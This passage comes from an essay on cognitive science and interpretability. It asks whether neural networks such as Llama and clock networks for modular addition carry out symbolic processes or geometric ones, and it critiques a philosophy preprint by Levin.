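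Griffiths and colleagues propose a similar division for the human mind. Psychologists used to infer symbolic processes from behaviour, such as people's ability to combine familiar ideas in new ways. Neural networks now produce much of the same behaviour, so Griffiths and colleagues argue that it no longer shows that the underlying process is symbolic. Symbols remain useful for describing the problem, and networks offer an increasingly complete account of how minds approximate the solution. Consistent with this, networks have such abilities after training on language, code and mathematics, all of which symbolic systems generate.

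Placing symbols at the computational level doesn't settle the dispute, because the realization reading makes a claim about the algorithmic level. Everyone agrees that the clock network solves a problem about discrete numbers. The dispute is about whether its intermediate states are symbols. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that this is open, writing that networks might simply implement symbol systems, or might be so different that we should drop symbols from theories of cognition, and that the truth probably lies in between. They call for new kinds of evidence to decide the question, including research on what happens inside networks. McCoy, who co-wrote both papers, now offers DISCOVER as evidence of this kind.

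Llama's month arithmetic shows that such research can settle some algorithmic questions. To find the month six months after August, the model could rotate August six places to February, or it could add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert that to a month. The transfers between tasks favour the second method. But the addition itself uses decimal circles, so the question of whether symbols are realized or only approximated comes up again within that step. Geiger and colleagues note that a computation can be described in more or less detail. "Add 6 and 8, then convert" could therefore be a correct coarse description of an algorithm whose finer steps are geometric. This would reconcile the two readings for Llama only if addition and conversion are as separate as the description implies. The conversion step is the less certain part, because nobody has yet explained how 14 becomes February.

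### Geometric networks and geometric computation

The claim that these networks compute geometrically is much narrower than the claim that all computation is geometric. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (Levin, 2026), a philosophy preprint, makes a strong version of the narrower claim. Levin argues that neural networks break with the Turing machine tradition and replace symbol manipulation with "geometric navigation" through a space of meanings. This presupposes that ordinary computers do not compute geometrically.

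Networks run on ordinary computers, but Levin regards this as an incidental engineering choice. Levin compares it to simulating the weather on a computer, which doesn't make the weather a computation. The comparison is weak because, unlike a simulated storm, which produces no actual rain, a simulation of addition still produces the sum.

Levin also relies on facts about high-dimensional spaces. For instance, Levin concludes that magnitude alone can't carry meaning in 768 dimensions because nearly all random vectors there have about the same length. But trained activations aren't random. A clock network places its numbers on a few circles, each of which needs only two dimensions, and an onion network uses magnitude to store the order of its tokens.

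The broader claim is easy to defend if "geometric" only means that we can describe a system's states as points in a space, but then the word applies equally to a pocket calculator and a clock network. The voltages on the calculator's chip form a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point. The symbols that enter the modulo-113 network are also lists of numbers, and they form 113 points at equal distances from one another. This is the triviality objection again, applied to the geometric reading.

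The claim means more only if particular distances or angles determine the answers, as they do in the clock algorithm. There are 59! ways, an 81-digit number, to arrange 59 numbers on 59 evenly spaced places on a circle. If the inputs and answers share one arrangement, only 58 of these, the 29 frequencies and their mirror images, let the clock's formulas add every pair correctly. In a network that has memorized the table with equidistant embeddings, by contrast, no arrangement is better than any other.

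Like the clock algorithm, a binary adding circuit depends on its code and would fail if someone reassigned the numerals at random. But the circuit corrects small errors by restoring a slightly wrong voltage to its proper level. In the clock algorithm, if the point for 10 moves a few degrees, the scores of all 59 answers change smoothly.
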